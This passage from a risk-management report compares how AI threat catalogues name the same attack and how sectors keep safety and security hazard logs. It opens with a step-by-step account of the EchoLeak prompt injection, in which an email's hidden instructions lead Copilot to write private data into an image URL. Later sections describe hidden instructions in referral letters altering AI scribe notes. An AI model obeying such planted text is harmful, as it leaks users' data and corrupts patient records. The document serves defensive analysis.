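1. The attacker sends an email to someone at the company. It contains instructions for the model, worded like ordinary advice to the reader.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and the search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
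3. The model follows the instructions and writes private information from those documents into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's screen fetches that address automatically to display an image, and the request carries the information out of the company.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses EchoLeak as an example of indirect prompt injection and notes that it has been described as a zero-click vulnerability, meaning that the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. The attack had to get past several protections, but the whole sequence has a single identifier, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it, so a hazard log should treat it as something that could happen, not as an incident.

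The attack needed access to private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues, who study which AI losses insurers will cover, think a system with all three features needs better controls before anyone insures it.

An accident needs only two of the three. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a supplier a summary of a project, and the assistant's search retrieves a confidential contract with a competitor. The assistant may send the contract's terms to the supplier with no attacker involved. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not prevent this, but a check on what leaves the company could stop both the accident and the attack. The accident and the attack share a cause, the missing check, but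 each needs its own frequency, as with the invented package names.

### Ten names for one attack

Some catalogue names describe the attacker's technique. Others describe the weakness that lets it work, the attacker's aim, or the result. The table sorts the names that fit EchoLeak by these four levels.

| Catalogue | Name | Level | What it describes in EchoLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Prompt injection (LLM01) | Technique | The email changes the model's behaviour |
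| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | Result | Internal material reaches an outsider |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Improper output handling (LLM10) | Weakness | The screen fetches an address that the model wrote |
| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Result, partway through | Copilot works for the attacker instead of the employee |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM prompt injection, indirect form (AML.T0051) | Technique | The attacker plants instructions in an email |
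| MITRE ATLAS | LLM data leakage | Result, although ATLAS lists it as a technique | The model gives up private information |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Indirect prompt injection | Technique, sorted by the attacker's aim | The attacker controls something the model reads |
| CWE | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting (CWE-1427) | Weakness | The application does not keep a stranger's text apart from instructions |
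| Microsoft, general usage | Cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) | Technique | Text from one source interferes with a request from another |
| Microsoft, description of the CVE | AI command injection that discloses information | Technique and result | The email and the theft together |

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning mentioned at the start, divides indirect prompt injection by what the attacker gains, so an email that steals data and one that makes the assistant useless belong under different subheadings. ATLAS uses tactics to record the attacker's aim. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list four for prompt injection: initial access, persistence, defence evasion and privilege escalation. They pair exfiltration, the removal of data, with LLM data leakage instead. A script that made a row for each pairing of technique and tactic would produce four prompt injection rows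 for the data-stealing email before adding any for the theft.

The improper output handling row depends on the edition. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer, which is how EchoLeak got the data out. The agent goal hijack row is more doubtful, and an analyst could leave it out, because the employee had only asked a question and Copilot was hardly acting as an agent.

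*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide, suggests a simpler division, in which the OWASP lists cover what can go wrong and ATLAS covers how adversaries cause it. This is a good first approximation, but it fails for the first entry on OWASP's own list, prompt injection, which is a method of attack. So a team can't tell an entry's level from the catalogue it came from.

Suppose a company expects a theft like EchoLeak once in twenty years, or 0.05 times a year (an invented figure). If it imports all ten names as separate risks, each at that rate, the rates in its register will add up to 0.5 thefts a year, or one every two years. The company can instead keep one record and list the names as labels. An earlier version of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an open-source collection of links between catalogues, similarly gives each of its 50 documented incidents one record. Each record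 notes the layers of the system where the attack started and spread, where the harm appeared and where detection failed.

### What a crosswalk can state

Many crosswalks record only that two entries are related. NIST's IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), allows such links but also defines more precise kinds. For one of these, the mapper treats each entry as a set and records whether the sets are equal, one contains the other, they overlap, or they share nothing. The mapper also states whether this judgement is based on the entries' wording, meaning or practical effect.

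SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a web standard for linking thesauruses and similar vocabularies, has a comparable set of terms.

| Relation of A to B | NIST's term | SKOS term | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal to | exactMatch | A is indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, B the same attack in NIST AI 100-2 |
| Narrower | Subset of | broadMatch | A is indirect prompt injection, B is OWASP's prompt injection |
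| Broader | Superset of | narrowMatch | A is OWASP's sensitive information disclosure, B is LLM data leakage in ATLAS |
| Overlapping | Intersects with | closeMatch or relatedMatch, depending on how near they are | A is agent goal hijack, B is indirect prompt injection |
| Unrelated | No relationship | None | A is agent goal hijack, B is NIST's confabulation |

The SKOS terms are easy to read backwards. "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader entry, so an import script that assumes the opposite will reverse the relation. SKOS also has no way to record that two entries are unrelated, so a missing link could mean that somebody compared them and found nothing in common, or that nobody compared them. The difference matters to a safety team because entries that nobody has compared may still be duplicates.

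The two categories in the fourth row overlap only partly. An attacker can redirect an agent without hidden text, for example by taking over another agent that it trusts, and hidden text can make a model insult its user without changing the model's goal.

None of the five relations fits a weakness and the technique that exploits it. CWE-1427 describes a fault in an application, while indirect prompt injection is a way of attacking one, so neither is a subset of the other. A hazard log needs a separate link for this pairing, such as "enables", the third of the four relations between similar records set out earlier.

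STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about computer security threats between organisations, has a "duplicate-of" link that can only connect two objects of the same type. Attack patterns and vulnerabilities are different types, so a program that follows the standard cannot mark indirect prompt injection, an attack pattern, as a duplicate of CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability. The program can record that the attack pattern targets the vulnerability, which is the correct relationship.

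However, the duplicate link is weaker than a hazard log needs, because the standard doesn't specify which of the two objects is redundant or what the recipient should do about it. Someone merging two logs has to choose the master record, then move the owner, open actions and links to it from the record being closed.

### Why links cannot be chained

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. SKOS allows this inference for exactMatch but deliberately not for closeMatch, because small differences would build up along the chain. It doesn't allow it for relatedMatch either. Overlaps also don't chain. For example, "multiples of three" overlaps with both "even numbers" and "odd numbers", but no number is both even and odd.

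The same thing happens with published mappings. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of LLMs and web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched OWASP's 2025 entries, except misinformation, with CWE weaknesses. They put CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, under both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. They explain, correctly, that one weakness can appear in different attack scenarios, and both links are valid.

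Two records that link to the same broad entry may have nothing else in common. Suppose the dose assistant's register has one record of the assistant showing a patient's notes to another patient, and one of an outsider extracting the developer's instructions. Both link to CWE-200. A program that follows those links would report the records as related, and someone merging them carelessly would close one. But the assistant could still show patients each other's notes after the hospital removed every secret from the developer's instructions.

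Singh and colleagues also matched prompt injection with five weaknesses: cross-site scripting, SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query), code injection, command injection and CWE-1427. Only CWE-1427 is specific to language models. The other four are older attacks in which a program treats data as instructions, and comparing them with prompt injection helps web developers who are new to LLMs. But anyone who read each match as an equivalence would conclude that SQL injection and cross-site scripting are the same problem, when they need different fixes.

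Chains are still useful for checking. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends comparing a language model's direct mapping with one produced by a different method, which can be a chain through a third framework. Any disagreement should be investigated. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both mappings rest on similar wording, so a person should review each pair of records that a chain links before they are merged.

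### How the published crosswalks and lists were made

The nine frameworks that Invicti names from OWASP's 2026 appendix differ in kind. ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK, its older counterpart for ordinary computer attacks, describe techniques. CWE describes weaknesses. NIST's profile for generative AI and OWASP's own agentic and data security lists describe risks, while the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix describe how an organisation should manage them. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity. Only some of these frameworks could contain a duplicate of an OWASP risk, and a link to the scoring system cannot indicate one.

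Fixed versions keep the links correct when the frameworks change, but the appendix then leaves out newer entries until someone updates it. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, and Leung and colleagues found 84 in the November 2025 version.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is much larger, mapping 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The earlier version mapped 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: ten from the LLM list, ten from the agentic list and 21 from the data security list. According to the Crosswalk's description, the purpose of every mapping file is to answer one question, "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" The links therefore connect vulnerabilities with controls, and two vulnerabilities can share a control without being duplicates. For example, a narrow access token can limit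 both an honest deletion and a malicious one.

Even OWASP's own lists overlap within the Crosswalk. The earlier version includes a suite of security tests that simulates an attack in six stages. It maps the stage that injects instructions to LLM01 on the LLM list, to ASI01 on the agentic list and to an entry on the data security list. A company that imported all three lists would have three rows for one test result, all from OWASP.

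That version also had a program that validated its content by checking the sections, links and counts in the files. These checks are worthwhile, but a file can have every section and a working link that leads to the wrong control.

Leung and colleagues merged catalogues to see how insurers treat each threat. Their list of 55 threats has separate entries for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and AI worms, which spread from one AI system to another. They acknowledge that, for insurance purposes, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together, and that worms are largely a way of spreading indirect prompt injection. They kept the entries separate so that an underwriter could trace each one to its OWASP or MITRE source, and because threats that look alike to a security team may fall under different insurance policies. They also acknowledge that the total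 of 55 partly reflects how finely the catalogues divide threats.

They have a good reason for keeping near-duplicates, since a label can determine who pays for a loss. One disputed question that Leung and colleagues describe is whether an injected email counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system under a cyber insurance policy. A register that replaced all the names with one might lose the word an insurer needs. The solution is to keep every name as a label and count the event once.

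The MIT AI Risk Repository merges on a much larger scale. The first version, in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, and later updates took the total past 1,600. Each row is a risk as one source described it, so two frameworks that both include prompt injection add a row each. The repository classifies rows by cause and subject, which makes similar ones easy to find but does not remove them. The total therefore reflects how much people have written about AI risks and overstates the number of different risks.

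Cisco wrote new entries instead of collecting existing ones. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 objectives (what an attacker wants), 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Separating aims from techniques avoids some of the confusion in the EchoLeak table. But each technique's code places it under one main objective, although Chang and colleagues note that a technique can serve several objectives or be one step in a longer attack. Direct prompt injection, for example, comes under goal hijacking, but in EchoLeak hijacking was only a means of stealing data.

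OWASP's agentic list uses "goal hijack" for a risk in which the agent's goal has changed, while Cisco's framework uses it for the attacker's objective. A team that merged the two headings would have to decide whether to include records of failed hijacking attempts.

The AI Risk Atlas is IBM's list of AI risks, with links to the OWASP, NIST and MIT lists, among others. Its companion software stores those links as SKOS relations, which distinguish an equivalent entry from a broader one. The software can also propose links by comparing the text of two entries or by asking a language model, and people then review the proposals.

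Few of these projects have tested whether independent mappers would make the same choices.

| Resource | Method | Size | Agreement between mappers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP appendix, 2026 | Links to fixed versions of frameworks | 10 risks, nine frameworks | No figure in OWASP's announcement |
| OWASP Crosswalk, September 2026 | Links from vulnerabilities to controls | 51 vulnerabilities, 25 frameworks | No figure in OWASP's announcement; the earlier version had automatic checks on structure |
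| Leung and colleagues | Entries from OWASP, MITRE and other sources, kept separate | 55 threats | Three people coded each threat against each insurance product and settled differences by discussion |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks copied from earlier frameworks, then classified | 777 risks at first, now over 1,600 | One reviewer coded the original entries |
| Cisco framework | New list with separate levels | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques | No chapter on the subject |
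| IBM AI Risk Atlas | IBM's own list, with typed links | Links to several outside lists | People review the proposed links |

The three coders in the insurance study judged whether a policy covers a threat, not whether two threats are the same, so even the best check in the table doesn't show whether entries are duplicates. The study of GitHub's advisories discussed earlier, with its kappa of 0.76, comes closer, but two people who agree fairly well on which OWASP heading fits a flaw might still disagree about whether an ATLAS entry and an OWASP entry mean the same thing. Before trusting a crosswalk, a company could test this cheaply by asking a safety analyst and a security analyst to judge the same fifty pairs of entries and comparing their answers.

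### What automatic matching gets wrong

Teams with hundreds of entries to compare will want a program to find the duplicates. A simple method counts the words that two names share and divides by the total number of distinct words across both names. A score of one means the names contain the same words, and a score of zero means they share none.

| Pair of names | Shared words | Score | Actual relation |
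| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI command injection" (Microsoft) and "command injection" (CWE) | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Different flaws with different repairs |
| "Indirect prompt injection" (NIST) and "cross-prompt injection attack" (Microsoft) | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | The same technique |
| "Misinformation" (OWASP) and "confabulation" (NIST) | 0 of 2 | 0 | Close in meaning |

No threshold handles all three pairs correctly, because one low enough to accept the second pair also wrongly accepts the first, and none above zero finds the third. Accepting the first pair is a serious mistake because developers fix command injection by keeping an attacker's text separate from the command that a program executes, and EchoLeak involved no such command. The model read an email and wrote an answer.

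More advanced programs turn each description into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. They can detect that misinformation and confabulation are close in meaning. They are worse at telling causes from effects. People often discuss prompt injection and data leakage together, for example, so descriptions of the two will look alike. Adding the full definitions helps less than one might expect, because catalogue entries often mention neighbouring risks to explain how they differ.

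*LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project that links many catalogues, shows how broad such groupings can become. Its row for prompt and input manipulation contains OWASP's prompt injection, system prompt leakage and agent goal hijack, two ATLAS techniques and ATT&CK's technique of disguising files. According to its notes, the row works at the level of a whole domain, and more detailed entries add links derived from keywords. The row is useful for finding relevant reading, but treating it as a list of duplicates would merge prompt injection, a way of getting text into a model, with system prompt leakage, the theft of text from it.

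The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a language model can produce a mapping that looks right to a reviewer but refers to a category that does not exist, or puts a real subcategory under the wrong parent. A simple program can catch these errors every time by comparing each code with the official list. It will not catch a real category chosen for a bad reason, but the second, independent mapping can help with that.

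### False merges

OWASP's misinformation and NIST's confabulation overlap enough that many records under one will fit the other. NIST's profile for generative AI uses confabulation only for confidently stated falsehoods, whereas OWASP's entry also includes incomplete or unsupported information and output distorted by biased data. Confabulation is therefore best recorded as a narrower entry than misinformation. A team that marks the two as equal could lose the records about answers that are true but leave out something important.

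The more dangerous match is with information integrity, another risk in the same NIST profile. Generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that blurs fact and fiction, including for deliberate disinformation campaigns. The entry mostly covers what people do with a model and how that affects public information. The two entries overlap where a model's own mistakes circulate widely, but a wrong dose on one nurse's screen does not belong under information integrity.

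Suppose a hospital's hazard log has one record of its assistant reporting drug interactions that do not exist, and another of people using its public chatbot to write false health leaflets in the hospital's name. Someone labels both "misinformation", and a script merges them. The developers connect the assistant to a checked reference source, test it and close the record. The leaflets continue, because a reference source does not stop people who want to write false advice. Limits on what the public chatbot will write, and a way to report abuse of the hospital's name, would have helped, but the log no longer lists the leaflet problem.

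Professional mappings can encourage this mistake. Singh and colleagues pair OWASP's misinformation entry with a category called "Content Manipulation and Social Engineering". Social engineering means deliberately tricking people, so a team that adopted the category name would file the dose assistant's unintentional errors under fraud. Singh and colleagues are on firmer ground in giving the entry no CWE weakness, since they attribute the problem to how LLMs generate text and not to a classic programming fault.

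Prompt injection has a less obvious version of the same problem. OWASP's definition covers accidents, such as the customer described earlier who innocently pastes in an old email containing "please cancel everything", but ATLAS describes only what adversaries do. If a team records the two entries as equal and keeps the ATLAS wording, its register will leave out the customer whose bookings were cancelled by accident. The team should record OWASP's entry as the broader of the two and give the accidental case its own row.

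## One log or two: practice in defence, rail and medical devices

Good labels help only if somebody compares the records, but safety and security teams often work in different parts of an organisation. Older industries have had longer to decide who compares them. UK defence keeps a single hazard log for each project. Medical device makers keep two risk files and pass items between them. A rail code of practice adds security to the hazard analysis that safety engineers already do. The National Health Service (NHS) in England now faces the same choice with AI products that write clinical notes.

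### A single log in defence

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants each project to have one hazard log, which everyone with a genuine need can read. Under MOD's *Hazard Log* (2022), procedure SMP11, one administrator adds, edits and closes entries, and everybody else has read-only access. The main contractor may run the log during development and hand it over to the ministry once the system is in service.

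Having one administrator edit the log is probably the procedure's best protection against duplicates, because that person sees every new entry. It works only if the administrator can recognise an old hazard under a new title. For a product built on an LLM, they would have to know, for instance, that Microsoft's "cross-prompt injection attack" and NIST's "indirect prompt injection" name the same hazard.

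SMP11 also requires the team to check each new hazard against the log for linked hazards or accident sequences. This check comes sixth in the ministry's list of steps, after the team has worked out the accident sequence, rated the risk, agreed the safeguards and given each safeguard an owner. A duplicate can therefore get its own rating and owners before anyone looks for the original. The ministry describes the order as a generic flow, so a team could move the check to the front, and should do so for entries copied from a threat catalogue.

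Every accident also has an entry listing the hazards that can lead to it, so an assessor can follow the log's many-to-many links from either end and add up risk by accident instead of by hazard. The log's reports must separate controls in place from those only planned, or an assessor might give credit for a dose limit that nobody has fitted yet.

The administrator never deletes a hazard, but closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records why. Neither label suits a duplicate, because the hazard it describes is in scope and credible. An engineer who later found a wrong-dose record marked "not considered credible" might remove a safeguard. A team that merges records needs a third label, such as "duplicate of H-12", similar to the notes the CVE programme leaves on rejected identifiers.

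Merging is also easier early on. MOD's *Hazard Log*, a shorter page in the ministry's toolkit, warns that poorly defined hazards can be very hard to reorganise once entered, because every change must be documented. The ministry advises agreeing on a structure before anyone enters data, which a team that starts by importing OWASP's ten headings has not done.

The suggested layout also lacks a field for the likelihood of an attack, so a team that wanted to record it would have to add one. The layout does have a field for the predicted probability of the "random element" of each hazard, but that covers failures such as worn-out components, which occur at a rate engineers can estimate. Attacks are not random in this sense, and neither, strictly, are design faults in software.

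If a project finds a hazard that is another project's responsibility, it must tell the person in charge of that project and record that it did so. The same rule could apply between safety and security teams. It might have helped the OpenAI teams that failed to connect their records before the Hugging Face intrusion.

However, the single log is a safety log. SMP11's steps for entering a hazard do not mention attackers, and the ministry manages cyber security through a separate approach called Secure by Design. MOD's blog post *Secure by Design* (2023) explains that this approach replaces an accreditation process that often added security at the end of a programme. Senior responsible owners and delivery teams are now accountable for the security of what they deliver. A defence project can therefore follow SMP11 exactly and still have a second list for security risks.

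### An attempt to join the two analyses

In November 2025 the UK government published an advisory, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses*, about a trial of shared software. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) hired a supplier to extend CAIRIS, an open-source program for analysing security requirements, so that it could also hold hazards, failures and accidents. The extended program lets users link a hazard to a security risk.

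Dstl tested the program on an invented case, an add-on that lets soldiers track drone deliveries of ammunition, batteries and medicine on a mobile device. The sponsor had named three unacceptable losses: death or injury, the loss of a drone, and the disclosure of information about deliveries of lethal aid. A safety team would naturally list the first and a security team the third, while either could list the second. A single short list of losses, agreed in advance, lets both teams link their entries to the same items.

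The supplier spent about a week on the task and produced 23 human factors and safety requirements and 8 security requirements, supported by 9 risks and 7 failures. The program showed and maintained the links well, but the finished document was less reliable. One engineer worked elsewhere and could not use the program, and under time pressure the team put that engineer's contributions straight into the document, so some failures listed there did not match the named failures in the program. Some requirements also seem to have been overlooked because several people were contributing at once. The team was sometimes confused about how security and human factors experts would understand the word "risk".

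The trial involved one small team working on one small product, so it can't show how often such problems occur. It does support the ministry's older rule that only one person should edit the log. A shared tool prevents mismatched names only while everybody uses it, and its users still need to agree on what the words mean.

Many of the requirements, such as one for detecting false GPS signals, concerned the whole drone and were outside the scope of the tracking add-on. The advisory recommends passing these on even if another team already has them, because the supporting analysis will still be useful and should save more effort than the duplication adds. This is sensible for requirements, because a duplicated requirement still calls for only one piece of work, but counting a risk figure twice changes the total.

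### Two files for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices manage safety risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For security, a 2016 technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, describes a separate risk process that runs alongside the ISO 14971 process and has much the same steps. The report is called TIR57. In 2023 AAMI published a full standard for security risk management, ANSI/AAMI SW96.

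An item passes from the security file to the safety file if it could hurt a patient. A proposed control for either kind of risk also passes to the other file if it might make the other kind of risk worse.

Suppose a tester finds that an infusion pump accepts dose commands from anyone on the hospital's network. The security team records the weakness, how hard it is to exploit and what an intruder could do with it, including reading patients' names. It passes the possibility of a wrong dose to the safety team, which rates the severity of an overdose and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The possible theft of names stays in the security file because it would injure nobody. If the security team then proposes to lock the pump after five wrong passwords, the safety team must review that too, since a nurse may need to change the dose in an emergency.

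Duplicates can arise at the handover. The safety file probably already has an entry for a wrong dose, caused by a software fault or a typing error. If a safety engineer opens a new hazard for the intruder, the file will have two overdose hazards. It would be better to add the intruder to the existing entry as another cause, with a separate likelihood. The security record should stay open because somebody still has to fix the pump's network connection, but it should refer to the safety file for patient harm instead of having its own rating.

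The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats the two processes as distinct but connected in its guidance on device cybersecurity. It asks manufacturers to assess security risks by how exploitable a weakness is, because past data cannot give a dependable probability of attack. When a manufacturer applies to market a device, it must also explain how it transfers security risks into the safety assessment. The manufacturer therefore needs a written rule for the transfer, but that rule can still create a new hazard entry for every risk transferred.

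The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) uses airliners to show why safety and security files need to share controls as well as risks. Large airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can take over if the other falls ill. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted strengthened cockpit doors that the crew could lock from inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Separate files would have listed the second pilot and the locked door as effective controls, without showing that the door could stop one pilot from taking over from the other.

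Johnson, who proposed keeping the disciplines separate, worked through an insulin pump example using TIR57's process. The method has five steps. The teams first agree on their goals, vocabulary and points for exchanging information. They then model how each discipline works, set out the argument each makes for the product, link the related items and update the links when something changes. Settling the vocabulary at the start addresses the confusion over "risk" in Dstl's trial.

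Johnson evaluated only part of the method and found "some utility" in it for modelling the relationships between safety and security and for finding organisational gaps. The thesis also lists unclear responsibilities and poor processes for accepting risk as obstacles. Linking two records does not solve either problem if nobody has the authority to act on the link.

### Security inside the railway hazard analysis

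The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), takes a third approach. It is aimed mainly at safety engineers, who are to consider attackers in their own risk assessments. It covers privacy, theft, and financial or reputational damage only if they lead to a safety problem, for example when stolen design documents help somebody plan an attack.

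Even so, a railway following the code has to consider systems with no direct bearing on safety, such as passenger wi-fi, which an intruder could use to reach other systems. Wi-fi would look out of place in a hazard log, so the railway needs to record it somewhere else, with a link to any hazard the intruder could cause.

NPSA includes threats in the assessment regardless of intent. It covers people who mean harm, criminals whose ransomware stops a safety system by accident, and employees who plug in an infected USB drive or choose a weak password. Sorting by intent would separate events that have the same effect on a train.

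The effect of a security incident on functional safety is extremely difficult to predict, so the code suggests treating the incident itself as a hazardous event with several possible outcomes, including lost availability. For example, if an intruder takes over the server that sends train positions to signallers, the log needs one entry for the takeover, with links to the accidents that could follow. Engineers don't have to guess whether the intruder will delete the positions or falsify them.

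The shortcut can itself cause double counting if the log already contains "signaller sees a train in the wrong place" with a frequency that includes tampering. The first-aid chatbot and the edited web pages overlap in the same way.

Railways can also record the effects of an attack as human error. According to *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses*, relatively cheap attacks on the systems signallers use can deprive them of information and force them into workarounds, which adds to their mental load and makes mistakes more likely. The safety team may then log a signaller's mistake while the security team logs an attack on a server. Comparing the titles of the two entries would not link them, but comparing the dates and affected systems might.

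Where safety and security staff are in separate groups, NPSA recommends joint reviews and suggests aligning the points at which each group approves a product. The organisation should record every conflict between safety and security, with the decision and the reason. Safety generally takes precedence, unless the risks of an insecure system are too great.

### AI scribes in the NHS

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The supplier must assess the product's safety under the NHS standard DCB0129, and the hospital or surgery that adopts it must do the same for its own setting under a second NHS standard, DCB0160. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells adopters to appoint a clinical safety officer and to develop a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework. The supplier has its own hazard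 log under DCB0129, so a scribe has two logs, not counting the security team's register. If the product counts as a medical device, the manufacturer will normally have an ISO 14971 file as well.

NHS England's guidance covers model errors and attacks in separate places. Its section on safety lists overreliance by staff and inaccurate or incomplete notes, such as one that turns a patient's hypothetical remark into a confirmed diagnosis. Indirect prompt injection comes under data and cybersecurity, with the example of an attacker extracting a user's personal data. If a hospital took its hazards only from the safety section, its hazard log would have no entry for an attack that changes what a note says.

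Digital Health's opinion article *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026) describes how such an attack might begin. A referral letter arrives by email, and somebody copies it into the hospital's system because the two organisations' records are not connected. The letter contains instructions that people cannot see but a model can read. The article quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", and calls this a direct risk to patient safety.

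If the scribe then records an allergy that the patient does not have, the model may have invented it or text planted in the letter may have caused it. These are two causes of one hazard, and each needs its own row. NHS England tells adopters to have staff review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. That review is a safeguard against both causes, so it should count only once.

Another control helps with only one of the causes. NHS England recommends integrating scribes with the electronic patient record, partly because copying and pasting by hand introduces errors. Integration would stop a clinician from pasting a letter into the wrong patient's notes. It would not remove hidden instructions from the letter, and a scribe that fetched letters automatically would read them without anybody pasting them in. A hazard log that listed integration as a control for "wrong information in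 the note", without separating the causes, would overstate its effect.

A published example log could settle whether hallucination and cyber attack belong together, but NHS England has not produced one yet. The guidance promised templates, including hazard logs, for early 2026. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, with updates up to April 2026, still lists example hazard logs among material due during 2026 and 2027. The standards may also change, since *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025) reports that NHS England has opened a formal review of both.

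Suppliers and other companies tend to keep safety and security apart in what they publish. Accurx, which sells a scribe to the NHS, asks users to report hallucinations and omissions, and provides its DCB0129 documents on request. A checklist from iatroX recommends a hazard log of omissions, invented details, words attributed to the wrong speaker, notes for the wrong patient and errors carried over from old notes. It puts encryption, access controls and incident response under a separate item. This is weak evidence of what hospitals record, but a hospital that followed the checklist would have no attacks in its hazard log.

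TORTUS, another supplier, has published more detail about its errors. It sorts hallucinations into complete fabrications (43%), contradictions of clinical facts (30%), mixtures of unrelated topics (17%) and unsupported statements about causes (10%). It then rates their potential harm before safeguards, using principles from DCB0129 and assuming the worst case, in which the clinician neither reviews nor corrects the note. A security team could make the same assumption when rating a note altered by hidden instructions. The two ratings would not be comparable if only one team allowed for the clinician's review.

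A 2026 list of health technology hazards combines both subjects. According to the journalist Jennifer Bresnick, it includes the misuse of AI chatbots, the cybersecurity of older medical devices and "digital darkness", meaning a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information. An attack through an old device could cause digital darkness, so combining the subjects in one list did not stop a possible cause and its effect from appearing as separate items.

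### Weighing one log against two

| Sector | Records | How a shared cause reaches the other team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | One hazard log per project, with security managed under Secure by Design | SMP11 has a cross-check between hazards, but no step for threats |
| Medical devices | A safety file and a security file | Risks and controls cross over when they could affect the other side |
| Rail | A safety assessment that includes attackers | Joint reviews where the teams are separate |
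| NHS scribes | Supplier's and adopter's hazard logs, plus security records | Left to the organisations, with example logs still to come |

Confidentiality is the best reason for keeping two records. SMP11 gives read access to the hazard log to everyone with a genuine need, including auditors, assessors and regulators. MOD also warns that the log could be used in legal proceedings. NPSA notes that information about threats and countermeasures might help an attacker find the remaining weaknesses, so an analysis that includes security needs more confidentiality than safety engineers are used to. For a scribe, the exact wording of a hidden instruction that gets past the supplier's filter should not be recorded in a document that dozens of people can open.

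Little of that detail needs to be in a hazard log, though. The safety team needs to know that text in a letter can change a note, what harm could follow and which control prevents it. A reference number can replace the wording. But an administrator who can't open the security record can't tell whether it duplicates another one, so at least one person has to see both records.

NHS England employs someone in roughly that position. In NHS England's podcast *Patient safety through cybersecurity*, Chris Day, a physiotherapist and trained clinical safety officer, describes working in the national cyber operations team, assessing what a cyber incident would do to patients. In one of Day's examples, an intruder alters a prescribing system so that staff give three times the correct dose of insulin. Someone with both kinds of training would see that this belongs beside an existing hazard for wrong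 doses, and would know which details to keep out of the log.

Safety and security assess likelihood differently, but this is a weaker reason for keeping separate logs. IET lists quantitative versus qualitative assessment of likelihood among the difficulties between the two disciplines, and the FDA's preference for exploitability reflects the same problem. Separate rows that state the basis for each likelihood, like those in the earlier table on invented package names, would solve this as easily in one log as in two.

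Security information also changes faster. IET describes cyber security as dynamic and safety analysis as static, and NPSA notes that attacks once limited to nation states become widely available during a system's life. Safety staff may not be there to follow these changes. Day says that NHS organisations often assign a clinical safety officer to a product only until it goes into use, then move them to another programme, although the contract may last 10 or 15 years. A link from a security record to a hazard log is of little use if nobody maintains the log, and an AI product can change with every new version of its model.

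A single log would not solve this problem, because copying every new vulnerability into the hazard log would overwhelm the safety committee, and reviewing the whole log at the committee's pace would leave the security entries out of date. Reviewing the entries that involve attackers more often seems more practical, whichever log they are in.

Somebody then has to accept the risk. Under SMP11, a hazard usually has no single owner apart from the person with overall authority, because different people own its controls, such as a contractor for a design change and a training authority for a course. Secure by Design makes the delivery team accountable for security, so a defence project can at least bring the safety and security decisions to the same leaders. This is harder elsewhere. IET found that in many organisations, the only people responsible for the combined risk are so senior that they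 may lack the technical competence or the time for detail.

With two logs, each team can approve its own half while nobody approves the total, but with one log a single person may sign for risks they don't understand. NPSA's suggestion of aligned approvals is a reasonable compromise, because both specialists sign at the same point and have seen each other's entries. Approval is more complicated in the NHS because the supplier and the hospital each hold part of the responsibility. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body is investigating AI scribes. According to *AI scribes in the NHS*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, the investigation will examine how people understand accountability for the scribes' safety, both locally and nationally.

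On balance, the number of logs matters less than whether the records share a list of accidents and defects, and whether one person is responsible for comparing them. A small company with a single chatbot could put everything in one restricted file. A hospital or device manufacturer has more reason to keep two, because many people read its logs and some security details are sensitive, provided that both logs use the same reference numbers. The IET similarly wants engineers to address safety and security together coherently, but does not advocate fully integrating the two disciplines.

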